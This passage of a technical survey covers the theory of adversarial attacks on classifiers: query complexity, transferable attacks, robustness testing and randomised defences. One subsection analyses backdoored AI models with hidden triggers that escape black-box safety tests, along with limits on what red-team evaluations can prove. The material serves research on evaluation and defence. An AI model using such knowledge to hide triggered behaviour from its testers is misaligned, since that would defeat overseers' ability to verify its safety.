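They conclude from the proof, as a rule of thumb, that a defender with a computing budget of about T² can build a defence against an attacker with budget T whenever a defence exists. For families of classifiers with limited VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, they find a defence that works even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

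In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) showed that the watermark is unnecessary when one side has much more computing power. The result assumes that one side can use programs of size S and the other only programs smaller than about √S, which is a million when S is a trillion. Under these limits, every task that is easy enough to learn has either an attack that beats all the weaker defenders or a defence that beats all the weaker attackers.

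Their example of a transferable attack uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each input contains an encrypted bit, which is the true label, and an unencrypted copy of it. A classifier can learn to read the copy and make no errors. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another next to it. The defender can't read the encrypted bit, so they can't tell whether the two bits match, and any answer they give is wrong about half the time.

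The general guarantee is much weaker than this example. With one choice of parameters, the defence may get up to 25% of the attacker's inputs wrong without detecting anything. Detection requires only that the defender flag attacks and ordinary inputs at rates that differ by 0.005 percentage points. The theorem does not cover an attacker and defender with equal budgets.

The proof relies on each input having only one correct label, because the defender treats disagreement between two classifiers as a sign of error. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed a task with many valid answers that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic. Any fixed model that the defender publishes for this task will fail. The attacker runs the model on its own answers until the model makes a mistake, using encryption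 to hide from the model how far the process has gone. A defender who computes a new answer after seeing the input can withstand the attack, and needs only about the square root of the computing power spent on training.

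## 2020–2021: Two definitions of query complexity

Digital signatures protect a classifier only from attackers with limited computing time. In 2020, two groups of researchers put no limit on computing time and counted only queries. Ashtiani and colleagues asked how many queries an attacker needs to find an adversarial example for every input on a list. Głuch and Urbanke, in a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2021, asked how many queries an attacker needs to fool the classifier half as often as an attacker who knows it completely. The two definitions can give very different counts for the same classifier, such as 9 queries under one and about 2,400 under the other.

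### An attacker who never misses

Ashtiani and colleagues begin with a class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers in the plane. The attacker knows the class but not which classifier in it they face. An adversarial example here is any point within reach of the input that the classifier labels differently from the input, whether or not either label is correct. The attacker receives n inputs and must return an adversarial example for every input that has one, and no other points. Ashtiani and colleagues call an attacker who always does this "perfect".

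The query complexity f(n) is the largest number of queries the attacker makes on any list of n inputs against any member of the class. Like the bounds for spam filters, it assumes no particular training method or distribution of inputs.

An attacker is efficient if f(n) grows at most linearly with n. For the earlier threshold classifiers, an attacker that queries each input and the two ends of its range uses 3n queries. With 1,000 inputs, that is 3,000 points, but a binary search among them finds all their labels in 12 queries.

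### Testing robustness from outside

A tester can face the same problem as an attacker. Suppose a company buys a classifier and can only send it inputs. To estimate the ordinary error rate, it can query the classifier once on each of 2,050 random inputs whose true labels it knows. The measured rate will be within 3 percentage points of the real one with 95% confidence. To measure adversarial risk, the company must also find out whether any point within reach of each input gets a different label.

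Ashtiani and colleagues call a class certifiable if a tester can estimate adversarial risk to any desired accuracy with a limited number of inputs and queries. The limits must hold for every member of the class and every distribution of inputs. This kind of certificate covers a whole classifier, whereas the certificates described earlier each covered one input.

A tester can use a perfect attacker's method by running the attack on a random sample and counting how often it succeeds, but an attacker can't always use a tester's method. For example, some classifiers in a class might have a secret blind spot near a particular input, and those that do might also give an unusual label to one publicly known flag input. The tester can learn whether the blind spot exists with one query to the flag input, but the attacker still has to find the blind spot.

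The number of queries the tester needs can depend on the shape of the region the attacker can reach. If the attacker may change two features by a total of at most 1, the points within reach form a diamond around the input. When the classifier's boundary is a straight line, and the input and the diamond's four corners all get the same label, every other point in the diamond gets that label too, by the convexity argument that Nelson and colleagues used for spam filters. Five queries are therefore enough to check each input, and the company needs 10,250 queries for its 2,050 inputs.

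If the attacker may instead move the input a straight-line distance of at most 1, the points within reach form a disc, and no fixed number of queries is enough. The boundary may be any line that just touches the disc, and each such line is identified by the angle at which it touches. From each query, the tester learns which side of the boundary a point is on, which rules out some angles. But an opponent who chooses the answers during the test can leave an unbroken range of angles open after any finite number of queries.

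A line that touches the disc in the middle of that range can be moved very slightly so that it either cuts the disc or misses it. Neither move changes any answer the tester has received, so the tester's verdict is wrong for one of the two lines. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this for testers who make no random choices. Random queries don't help much, because the opponent can also choose the touching line at random and move it by so little that a fixed number of queries will almost never detect the difference.

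This impossibility comes from demanding an exact answer. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore also define a tolerant version, in which the tester may count an input as vulnerable if its nearest adversarial example is slightly out of reach, up to a distance of 1 + γ. The tester can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. With k corners on the outer circle, the polygon contains the inner disc if

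(1 + γ) cos(π/k) ≥ 1

For γ = 0.01, 23 corners are enough, while 22 are slightly too few. Including the input itself, the company needs 24 queries per input, or 49,200 in total. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, would take 223 corners and about ten times as many queries.

With hundreds of features, the roundness of the ball makes this method as impractical for a tester as it was for a spammer. Lowd and Meek's method still works if the tester knows the boundary is flat, but a tester can't assume that of a neural network.

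Even with tolerance, some classes can't be tested with any finite number of queries. Suppose each classifier in a class gives the label 1 to a single secret point and 0 to everything else. However many points the tester has queried, the secret one could still be somewhere else within reach of the input, or far away. Yet the class is very simple as measured by its VC-dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible combination. The VC-dimension is 1 here, because no classifier in the class gives the label 1 to two points, compared with 3 for straight boundaries in the plane.

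A witness set helps the tester. It is a fixed set of points whose labels always reveal whether an input has an adversarial example. The diamond's corners, together with the input, form one. Ashtiani and colleagues show that a finite witness set exists when the opposite-labelled part of the region within reach has only finitely many smallest possible forms. The tester needs one point from each. If a perfect attacker chooses all queries in advance, the points they query also form a witness set.

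### If attacks are easy, so is robust learning

Ashtiani and colleagues' main result, Theorem 28, connects the attacker's queries to the number of training examples a defender needs. It makes three assumptions:

- A perfect and efficient attacker exists who queries only points within reach of the listed inputs.
- Some classifier in the class has an adversarial risk of zero.
- The class is properly compressible, meaning that a learner can keep a small part of any labelled sample and rebuild from it a member of the class that fits the whole sample.

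Thresholds are an easy case of compression. A learner with any number of labelled points needs to keep only two, the highest point labelled −1 and the lowest point labelled +1, and can then put the threshold between them.

Let v be the VC-dimension, a the adversarial risk that the defender will accept, and t = v/a². By the theorem, on the order of t log² t examples are enough to learn a classifier with adversarial risk at most a. Apart from the logarithms, this matches the number of examples that ordinary learning needs when no classifier in the class is perfect.

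The proof uses the attacker's queries as training data. Suppose the defender has 1,000 examples and the region within reach of each is the diamond. The attacker would query four corners per example. Since some classifier in the class has no adversarial examples on this data, the defender can give each corner the same label as the example at the diamond's centre, which makes 5,000 labelled points including the original examples.

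Now suppose another classifier in the class fits all 5,000 points. The attacker would receive the same answers from it as from the perfectly robust classifier, so it would also find no adversarial examples. Because the attacker always finds an adversarial example if one exists, this classifier has none near the 1,000 examples. The robust learning problem therefore reduces to an ordinary one with five times as many points.

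The proof must still show that the classifier will be robust on new inputs. Compression reduces the 5,000 points to a few, and the proof replaces any corner among them with its original example plus a few bits that record which corner it was. If a classifier can be rebuilt from a few examples and is robust on all the others, that robustness is unlikely to be luck, so it will probably extend to new inputs.

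In the other direction, the theorem shows that if robust learning is hard for a properly compressible class, finding adversarial examples is hard too. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of robust learning "may not actually matter" when attackers can make only a limited number of queries.

The theorem supports only a narrow version of this idea, because it rules out only attackers who never miss. For a straight boundary and a disc, no fixed number of queries is enough for a perfect attacker. But an attacker who queries 23 evenly spaced points on the edge of the disc misses only boundaries whose distance from the input is between 0.991 and 1. A defender who relied on the theorem would therefore be protected in about 1% of the range of distances.

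The same case shows that attacks can be hard, in this strict sense, even when robust learning is easy. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a class is robustly learnable whenever both the class and its margins have finite VC-dimension, where a classifier's margin is the set of inputs that an allowed perturbation can move across its boundary. Straight boundaries with disc-shaped perturbation sets satisfy both conditions.

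It is also unclear how often robust learning is hard. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a class with VC-dimension 1 for which no finite number of examples is enough if the learner must choose a classifier from the class itself. They also showed that a learner who may go outside the class always succeeds, but their best method can need a number of examples exponential in the VC-dimension. They did not prove that every method needs that many.

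According to Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, the best known general methods still need exponentially many examples. Allowing some tolerance in the distance, which also helps the tester, reduces this to a number proportional to the VC-dimension, without further assumptions about the class.

A later line of work assumes that the defender has a perfect attacker and counts how many times the defender must call it during training, not how many times the attacker queries a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies learners whose only information about which changes are possible comes from this attacker.

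### How much a clean test proves

Testers of today's AI systems face a similar problem when a system misbehaves only on rare inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves badly when an input contains a hidden trigger and otherwise behaves identically to a safe model. If 1 in 1,000 test inputs contains the trigger, a tester who draws inputs at random needs 1,000 queries on average to find one, and 2,996 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

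The trigger may be much more common in use than in testing. A car maker might test mostly in dry weather and sell to someone who drives only in snow. Let r be the share of test inputs with the trigger, s the share in use, and L the extra harm that the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, Srivastava proves, the tester's estimate of the harm in use must be off on average by at least

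(sL/4)(1 − r)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one. With r = 0.001, s = 0.5, L = 1 and 100 tests, that is 0.11.

Choosing queries cleverly may not help. Srivastava scatters the triggers so that every new query, however the tester picks it, has probability r of hitting one. With m queries, the tester's chance of finding any trigger is at most mr. But triggers scattered like this are on average just as rare in use as in testing, so the tester's estimate can't be far wrong. With r = 0.001, the guaranteed error is below 0.00025. A large hidden risk requires someone who knows where the triggers are and steers inputs towards them, like the holder of a key to a backdoor. Srivastava also stresses that these are worst cases and don't show how many trained models have such triggers.

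Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what testers can conclude when a model gives no harmful answers during testing. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of giving none across 299 independent prompts, so 299 clean results are good evidence against a harm rate that high. The same number of clean results is weaker evidence against lower harm rates. Suppose a tester can run 100,000 prompts to find out whether the harm rate is p or half of p. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results won't double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

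A good attack can provide more evidence with fewer queries. In an example of Kaur's, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A tester who sends fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean results for the same evidence if the harm rate were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones. But if the attack succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, a failed attempt would not change the odds.

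Some audits need few queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had simulated auditors estimate the difference between each classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The auditors made between 4 and 100 queries per estimate, and extra queries and computing power helped them more than seeing inside the classifier. In another task, where the auditors had to notice when a developer had reported the classifier's answer to a different input, access to the classifier's inner layers mattered most. This fits the difference between ordinary error and adversarial risk, because random queries are good for measuring averages but poor for finding what someone has hidden.

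### Half the success of an attacker who knows everything

Ashtiani and colleagues require the attacker to succeed on every list, against every classifier in the class. Głuch and Urbanke require much less. Their attacker faces a classifier trained by a known method on a random sample, and has to do reasonably well on the inputs the classifier ordinarily receives.

The attacker makes up to q queries and then commits to a rule, p, which says where to move every possible input. The rule may move an input by at most ε. Once it is fixed, the attacker can't query the classifier again. Głuch and Urbanke took this arrangement from transfer attacks that use queries to train the substitute. The rule's success is the probability that it produces an error:

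AR(f, p) = P[f(p(X)) ≠ h(X)]

As before, f is the classifier, h gives the true labels and X is an ordinary input. No rule can do better than the adversarial risk AR(f, ε), which is what the unbounded attacker achieves. The query complexity of attacking a training method is the smallest q for which some attacker satisfies

AR(f, p) ≥ ½ AR(f, ε)

with probability at least 0.99 over the random choice of training sample.

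This attacker lacks only the training sample and any random choices made in training, so they can train any number of their own classifiers. The definition therefore accounts for transfer attacks. If an attack rule developed on those classifiers reaches half the adversarial risk 99% of the time, the query complexity is zero.

Głuch and Urbanke chose the numbers ½ and 0.99, and they also give a general version in which both can vary. They note that one could instead count the queries needed to attack one given input, or measure success in absolute terms.

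### Counting the attacker's possible endings

Głuch and Urbanke's Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on this number for any training method. For each rule p, consider the probability that training produces a classifier on which p reaches half the adversarial risk. Let w be the highest such probability for any rule. It measures how well an attacker can do without queries. The theorem says that

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / w)

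The proof works by counting outcomes, as in the lower bound for finding a secret threshold. The attacker's strategy can be drawn as a tree that splits in two at each query. After q queries, the tree has at most 2^q leaves, and at each leaf the attacker commits to one rule.

Any single rule works on at most a fraction w of the classifiers that training might produce, so the rules at all the leaves together work on at most a fraction 2^q · w. This bound must be at least 0.99, and taking logarithms gives the theorem. For example, if the best rule works on one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

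Głuch and Urbanke's own proof uses entropy, which is within one of the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a random outcome with the best questioning strategy. Counting leaves gives the same bound and also works when the classifier reveals more per query. If each query has K possible answers, the tree has up to K^q leaves, so the logarithm must be to base K. A classifier that returns a 32-bit score could therefore reduce the guaranteed minimum number of queries by a factor of 32.

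Random training data gives a random decision boundary. Głuch and Urbanke summarise their theorem as a rule of thumb that the higher the entropy of the boundary, the harder the attack. Intuitively, an attacker who can't guess the boundary has to use queries to learn about it.

However, only some kinds of uncertainty about the boundary force the attacker to make queries. The earlier classifier on the line has a true threshold of 0.50 and ε = 0.01. If training can put the classifier's threshold anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, to a hundred decimal places, the threshold has about 329 bits of entropy. Yet the attacker needs no queries, because moving inputs at or above 0.50 down by 0.01 and all others up by 0.01 is the best possible attack for every threshold. Here w is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

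Uncertainty about which rule to use protects a classifier. The theorem's log₂(1/w), which Głuch and Urbanke call a "geometric-like notion of entropy", measures this uncertainty directly.

A perfect attacker, as Ashtiani and colleagues define it, would still need to query this classifier. The rule moves every input, including many that have no adversarial example, and a perfect attacker is not allowed to return failed attempts.

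### A thousand blind spots

A made-up classifier shows how the definitions differ when the attacker needs to search. Its inputs fall into 1,000 equally likely cells, and the true label is the same throughout each cell. The classifier labels everything correctly except for one blind spot in each cell, so small that ordinary inputs almost never land on it. The blind spot is in one of ten places, all within reach of every input in the cell. Random choices in training decide which place it is, separately for each cell. The attacker knows the ten places but not these choices.

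The risk is almost zero. The adversarial risk is 1, because every input has an adversarial example within reach.

To apply Theorem 1, consider an attacker who makes no queries. Their rule must send each input to one of the ten places. On average it succeeds on a tenth of each cell, whether they choose one place per cell or divide the inputs among several. To reach half the adversarial risk, they would have to do five times better than average over 1,000 independent cells. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its average, puts the probability of this at no more than 2 to the power −1,000D, where

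D = ½ log₂(0.5/0.1) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.737

So w is at most about 2⁻⁷³⁷, and the attacker needs at least 737 queries.

In practice they need more. The obvious attack is to query the places in a cell one by one until the label is wrong. After nine failures, the blind spot must be in the tenth place, so the search never takes more than nine queries. The average is

(1 + 2 + … + 9 + 9) / 10 = 5.4

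The attacker can fool the classifier on half of all inputs by searching fewer than half the cells. In each unsearched cell, they can spread the inputs evenly over the ten places and fool the classifier on exactly a tenth of them. If they search a fraction c of the cells, they succeed on c + (1 − c)/10 of all inputs, which is one half when c = 4/9. Searching 4/9 of 1,000 cells at 5.4 queries each takes about 2,400 queries.

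No attacker can do much better. Searching a cell raises the attacker's success there from a tenth of the cell to all of it. That gains nine-tenths of a cell for an average of 5.4 queries, or one-sixth of a cell per query. Giving up partway through a cell gains less per query on average. With the 99% requirement, the query complexity is between 2,370 and about 2,540.

Theorem 1 gives less than a third of this because its proof allows every answer to provide a full bit of information. Identifying one of ten places takes about 3.3 bits. The search needs 5.4 queries because the attacker usually gets the answer they expected, which is that the place they tried isn't the blind spot.

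| Measure | What it measures | Value for this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Share of ordinary inputs with a wrong label | Almost 0 |
| Adversarial risk | Share of inputs with an adversarial example within reach | 1 |
| Ashtiani and colleagues | Queries needed to be sure of an adversarial example for one listed input | 9 |
| Głuch and Urbanke | Queries needed to fool the classifier on half of all inputs | About 2,400 |

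### Attacking one input or all of them

An attacker who wants to fool this classifier on one input needs only 5.4 queries on average. The figure of 2,400 doesn't mean that the attacker will avoid being caught or that the input's owner is safe. If the classifier approved loans, an applicant could get a wrong decision on their own application in a few attempts. Głuch and Urbanke's number is more relevant to someone who wants to sell a method that works for many applicants.

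The two numbers can also change independently. If training picked one of the ten places at random and put the blind spot there in every cell, the adversarial risk would still be 1, and one input would still take up to nine queries. But one search would reveal every blind spot, so the number of queries needed to attack half of all inputs would fall from about 2,400 to at most nine. A defender who measured only the queries needed to attack single inputs would miss this drop.

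A worst-case count can make a classifier look secure because of one unusual input. If one cell had a million possible places for its blind spot instead of ten, a perfect attacker would need up to 999,999 queries for an input in that cell, and Ashtiani and colleagues' number would rise accordingly. The other 999 cells would be as easy to attack as before, so Głuch and Urbanke's number would hardly change.

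Adversarial risk stays at 1 through all of these changes. It would still be 1 if every cell had 1,000 possible places for its blind spot, although finding one blind spot would then take about 500 queries on average, and fooling the classifier on half of all inputs would take about 250,000. Adversarial risk does describe what happens if the attacker learns the random choices made in training, because the attacker then needs no queries in any of these cases.

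The number of queries under Głuch and Urbanke's definition also depends heavily on how much of the adversarial risk the attacker aims for. Against the original 1,000 cells, an attacker who aims for a tenth of it needs no queries, because spreading the inputs over the ten places is enough. An attacker who aims for all of it has to search every cell, which takes about 5,400 queries on average.

Because the target is a share of the adversarial risk, a better classifier can have a lower query complexity. If a defender removes every blind spot, the adversarial risk is zero, so the target of half that risk is also zero and the attacker needs no queries. If one blind spot remains, the attacker has to search only one cell. A query complexity of nine could therefore describe a classifier that is wrong about almost everything after nine queries, or one on which even an unbounded attacker succeeds only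 0.1% of the time. A defender has to report the adversarial risk as well to distinguish the two.

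## 2021: Which learning methods are costly to attack

Two learning methods can produce equally accurate classifiers that take very different numbers of queries to attack. Głuch and Urbanke used their Theorem 1 to compare several methods. By that theorem, an attack takes many queries if no single rule for altering inputs works on more than a tiny share of the classifiers that training might produce. They proved some of their results, derived others from an unproved conjecture, and supported the rest with informal arguments.

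### Nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each input the label of the closest one. Głuch and Urbanke tested it on two parallel lines of length m, a distance z apart. Inputs are labelled −1 on the lower line and +1 on the upper line. The classifier stores 2m random examples, about one per unit of length on each line. The attacker may move an input by z/10.

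An input on the upper line gets the wrong label if the closest example is on the lower line. That line is at least z away, so the error requires a gap of about 2z between examples on the upper line. If the attacker moves the input a tenth of the way across, a gap of about 1.79z is enough. The gaps fall at random, and finding one gives an attacker almost no information about the others.

Głuch and Urbanke proved that a sufficiently good attack needs on the order of m queries when z is large enough. The success of any fixed rule depends on many nearly independent gaps, so its chance of doing much better than average shrinks exponentially with m. Theorem 1 uses the logarithm of that chance, which is proportional to m.

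"Sufficiently good" is a strong condition here. The definition of query complexity requires an attacker to achieve half of the unbounded attacker's success, but the proof rules out only attackers that exceed a larger share, which is always above three quarters.

An attacker can achieve much of the unbounded attacker's success without any queries by pushing every input straight towards the other line. Suppose z is 5 and the examples on the other line are densely packed. The chance that a stretch of length L has no examples is about e^(−L), so the risk is about e^(−10), or 0.005%. The straight push succeeds on about 0.013% of inputs and the unbounded attacker on about 0.018%, so the push achieves 73% of the possible success. The query complexity is therefore zero under the definition.

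The unbounded attacker does better because they know where the gaps are and can push inputs diagonally towards the middle of one. Only this extra success takes a number of queries proportional to m. By the same calculation, the straight push succeeds less than half as often as the unbounded attacker once z exceeds about 14.5. At that distance, even the unbounded attacker succeeds on only about one input in 100 billion.

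Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in more dimensions. They note that for the concentric spheres in d dimensions, the method might need 2^(d log d) examples, ignoring constants, and infer that an attack would take about as many queries. With 500 dimensions, that is more than 10¹³⁰⁰ examples, so nobody could build the classifier.

### Straight boundaries

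A learner could instead separate the two lines of inputs with a straight boundary. Głuch and Urbanke argue informally that the two binary searches described earlier are enough to locate it. Each search takes ten queries, so the total is 20, however many examples the learner used.

The attacker doesn't need those 20 queries. A boundary that separates two long lines must run almost parallel to them, so pushing every input straight toward the other line is nearly the best attack, wherever exactly the boundary lies.

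If the learner puts the boundary halfway between the two classes, as a support vector machine does, an input moved by z/10 never reaches that boundary. The adversarial risk and the query complexity are therefore both zero. Głuch and Urbanke call this case degenerate.

Głuch and Urbanke suspect that query complexity depends on how many numbers are needed to describe the classifier. A straight boundary in the plane takes two, while a nearest-neighbour boundary takes about one per example. They note that the VC-dimension doesn't capture this connection, because query complexity can be far higher than it.

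### Quadratic networks on the spheres

The boundary of the quadratic network trained on the concentric spheres is an ellipsoid. About d² numbers describe an ellipsoid in d dimensions, so Głuch and Urbanke expect that about d² queries would be enough to attack the network, or 250,000 for d = 500, though they haven't constructed such an attack.

The lower bound relies on symmetry. The data look the same from every direction, so training should be equally likely to produce the ellipsoid in any orientation. An attacker who trains their own network gets an ellipsoid with a different orientation.

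The region between an ellipsoid and a sphere is hard to analyse, so Głuch and Urbanke replaced the network's errors with a simpler shape, a single cap with a random centre that covers 1% of one of the two spheres and contains all the errors. They let the attacker move inputs far enough for an unbounded attacker to succeed on half of that sphere, which is a distance of about 0.104 for the inner sphere with d = 500.

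They proved that the number of queries needed to attack the cap grows in proportion to d. The proof compares two possible caps whose centres are nearly at right angles. Some inputs can reach either cap but not their overlap, so a fixed rule has to send each of these inputs to one cap or the other and can't be nearly perfect for both. In high dimensions almost all pairs of directions are nearly at right angles, so a rule that is nearly perfect for one cap fails on almost all others.

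The inputs that force this choice make up only about 0.04% of the sphere, so the proof excludes only attackers who get more than about 99.96% of the unbounded attacker's success. The constants are also small. "Nearly at right angles" means within 1.8 degrees, and with 500 dimensions only about half of all caps are that close. As a result, the proof guarantees a minimum of just 2 queries for an attacker who must succeed 99% of the time. In higher dimensions, this minimum grows by about one query for every 1,400 dimensions.

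Głuch and Urbanke also describe an attack on the cap that takes on the order of d queries. The attacker queries random points on both spheres and averages those that get the wrong label. This average lies roughly in the direction of the cap's centre, so the attacker pushes every input that way. A normal approximation suggests that about 20,000 queries are enough in 500 dimensions. The number is this high because only 1 query in 100 on the right sphere finds an error.

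Going from one cap to the real network takes further steps, none of which has a complete proof.

| Where the errors are | Minimum queries, ignoring constants | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One random cap | d | Proved for attackers above 99.96% of the unbounded attacker's success |
| k independent random caps | d | Depends on the cap conjecture |
| k caps in a given arrangement, rotated at random | d/k | Depends on the cap conjecture |
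| Quadratic network with 1% risk | d | Conjectured |

The results for several caps rely on the fact that an attacker who faces one real cap can invent k − 1 others, run an attack designed for k caps, and answer any query that lands in an invented cap without querying the classifier. If attacking k caps were easy, attacking one small cap would therefore also be easy, at least some of the time.

The cap conjecture is that this is impossible. An attacker who faces a single cap of size 1%/k would need on the order of d queries to get, with probability 1/(3k), even 1/(2k) of the unbounded attacker's success. Głuch and Urbanke describe their proved result as the case k = 1, but it covers only attackers who get more than 99.96% of the unbounded attacker's success, whereas the conjecture for k = 1 covers all who get at least half.

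The third row of the table probably fits the network most closely. An ellipsoid's axes are at right angles to one another, so errors along different axes form a fixed arrangement. If the errors spread over most of the axes, k is close to d and the bound d/k shrinks to a constant.

### How much larger a change the classifier can tolerate

Głuch and Urbanke conclude that a classifier can tolerate changes √d times larger against an attacker limited to fewer than about d queries than against an unbounded attacker. With 500 dimensions, that is about 22 times larger. They compare their cap bound, which applies to changes of about 1/√d, with their earlier limit for unbounded attackers, log(η/δ)/d, which allows changes of only about 1/d when the risk is constant.

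However, Gilmer and colleagues showed that this limit is far too low at a risk of 1%, where unbounded attackers also need changes of about 1/√d to reach the cap.

Comparing the attackers at the same success rate gives a much smaller gain. Suppose, as the cap conjecture would imply, that an attacker with too few queries can't reach half of the unbounded attacker's success rate. At a distance of 0.104, this attacker would succeed on less than 25% of the sphere. The unbounded attacker reaches 25% at a distance of about 0.074. The classifier would therefore tolerate changes 1.4 times larger against this attacker, and this factor doesn't grow with d.

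The two attackers' success rates can still differ widely at larger distances. If both may move inputs by 0.15, the unbounded attacker succeeds on about 85% of the inner sphere. An attacker without queries doesn't know where the cap is, so any rule they choose succeeds on only about 2% on average. The number of queries needed to close most of that gap is unknown.

### Accurate classifiers with unpredictable errors

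Theorem 4 of Głuch and Urbanke applies to any learning method that meets three conditions:

- **Unpredictable errors.** Any particular point within the attacker's reach is an error in at most a fraction Cδ of training runs.
- **High adversarial risk.** The adversarial risk is at least η in at least 99% of training runs.
- **Low risk.** The risk is at most δ in at least 99% of training runs.

The query complexity is then at least

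q ≥ log₂(η / (3Cδ))

The proof starts with any fixed rule that sends each input to one altered point. Each altered point is an error in at most a fraction Cδ of training runs, so the rule succeeds on at most a fraction Cδ of inputs, averaged over all runs.

To satisfy the definition, it must succeed on at least η/2. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean Cδ reaches η/2 in at most a fraction 2Cδ/η of runs. Theorem 1 then gives a bound of log₂(0.99η/(2Cδ)). Allowing the second and third conditions to each fail in 1% of runs changes the 2 in the denominator to a 3.

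Other researchers had argued that accuracy and robustness might conflict. Głuch and Urbanke present Theorem 4 as a reason to think that the conflict disappears for query-bounded attackers, because the guarantee improves as the risk falls. But it improves by only one query each time the risk halves. With η = 1/2, C = 1 and a risk of 10⁻²⁰, the theorem guarantees 64 queries. With a risk of 1%, it guarantees at most 6, even if every input has an adversarial example.

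The first condition is the most demanding. If one point within reach is an error in 10% of training runs, then Cδ is at least 0.1 and the theorem can't guarantee more than 2 queries. A learning method can have very low risk and still fail this condition, because that point might never occur among ordinary inputs.

Głuch and Urbanke also apply the theorem to the quadratic network, with changes of up to 0.1. They assume that the risk hardly varies between training runs and that errors are at most C times as common just off the spheres as on them. Under these assumptions, a risk of 2^(−k) gives a bound on the order of k queries.

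The high adversarial risk comes from geometry, since even a small cap expands quickly in many dimensions. With 500 dimensions, though, a change of 0.1 expands a cap enough only if the risk is already around 1%, and at that risk the formula gives a lower bound of at most 2 queries. A far more accurate network might also have a high adversarial risk at this distance, but someone would have to measure it.

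### A defence for any classifier

The defences so far depend on how the classifier was trained. Głuch and Urbanke had described a wrapper that adds randomness to any trained classifier in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*. From here on, ε is the smallest distance between the two classes, and ε′ is the largest distance the attacker may move an input.

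The wrapper divides the input space into random cells no wider than ε. It gives each input the label that the original classifier gives most often to ordinary inputs in the same cell. Since the classes are at least ε apart, all ordinary inputs in a cell have the same true label. The wrapper can get a cell wrong only if the original classifier is wrong on at least half of the ordinary inputs in it, so its risk is at most twice the original classifier's.

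An attacker has to move the input into another cell to change the label, but doesn't know where the borders are. The probability that a border separates two given points a distance ε′ apart is at most on the order of √d · ε′/ε. For the spheres, with ε = 0.3, d = 500 and ε′ = 0.001, the bound is about 7.5%, ignoring constants.

If the defender keeps the same cells for k queries, the bound on the attacker's success grows up to k times. In their 2021 paper, Głuch and Urbanke restate this as a lower bound on query complexity, on the order of

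ε / (√d · ε′)

In the example, this is about 13 queries. If the attacker may move inputs by 0.01, it is about 1.

The original 2019 theorem is safer to use than its restatement in terms of query complexity. The theorem limits the share of inputs on which the attacker succeeds, whereas query complexity compares the attacker with an unbounded one. If the wrapped classifier has no adversarial examples, its query complexity is zero by definition, whatever the formula gives.

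The wrapper also protects against unbounded attackers who know the cells, but its guarantee then has d in place of √d. For the spheres, that guarantee covers changes on the order of 0.3/500, or 0.0006. The guarantee against k queries covers changes on the order of 0.3/(22k). The two are equal when k is about 22, and for larger k the guarantee against unbounded attackers is stronger.

A defender could also draw new cells for every query, so that earlier answers no longer help the attacker. But the same input would then sometimes get different labels, so an attacker who wants to fool the classifier on one input could keep resubmitting it. With a 7.5% chance of success each time, this would take about 13 attempts on average.

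The larger obstacle is computation. Covering the inner sphere in 500 dimensions with cells no wider than 0.3 takes more than 10⁴⁰⁰ cells, and almost none of them would contain data for working out the usual label. The 2019 paper suggests sampling points from the whole cell instead, but the guarantee then needs further assumptions. It also shows that a related version of the wrapper does better when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface.

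Głuch and Urbanke hope for an efficient defence that needs only query access to the original classifier and forces attackers to make a number of queries exponential in d. They write that such a defence "would arguably solve the adversarial robustness problem".

### Transfer attacks and real data

The attacker in this model can train any number of copies of the classifier, and the bounds for the two lines and the spheres depend on those copies helping the attacker little. A copy of the nearest-neighbour classifier has gaps in different places from the original, and a copy of the quadratic network has an ellipsoid with a different orientation.

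Separately trained image classifiers often share errors, as the transfer attacks described earlier show. An attacker may therefore learn enough from copies of a classifier to reduce the query complexity to zero.

Images also lack the symmetry of the spheres. Rotating a point on a sphere gives another ordinary input, but applying an arbitrary rotation to a photograph's list of pixel values gives something that looks like noise. We therefore have no reason to expect training on photographs to put errors in a random direction.

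Comparing learning methods by query complexity alone can also be misleading. For the spheres, Głuch and Urbanke consider the method of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, which needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn a robust classifier, or about 60 billion in 500 dimensions. With that much data, the adversarial risk is already small, so the number of queries hardly matters. They add that nearest neighbour, the quadratic network and this method need such different amounts of data that it isn't clear how to compare them directly.

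### Later theory

Głuch's later work on robustness limits computing power instead of queries. The transferable attacks that Głuch and colleagues introduced in 2024 are directly relevant to the 2021 definition, because the attacker never sees or queries the defender's model.

Where such an attack exists, a query limit can't help the defenders it applies to. However, the attack's inputs only have to look ordinary, while the 2021 attacker is allowed to move each input only a short distance.

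In their 2025 paper, Gluch and colleagues also consider limits on the number of examples the attacker and defender may each draw. Under cryptographic assumptions, there is a task with many valid answers for which no model trained on about K examples withstands attackers who draw only slightly more than √K. But if the defender can draw about √K further examples after seeing the attacker's input (about a thousand if K is one million), they can withstand attackers who draw about K.

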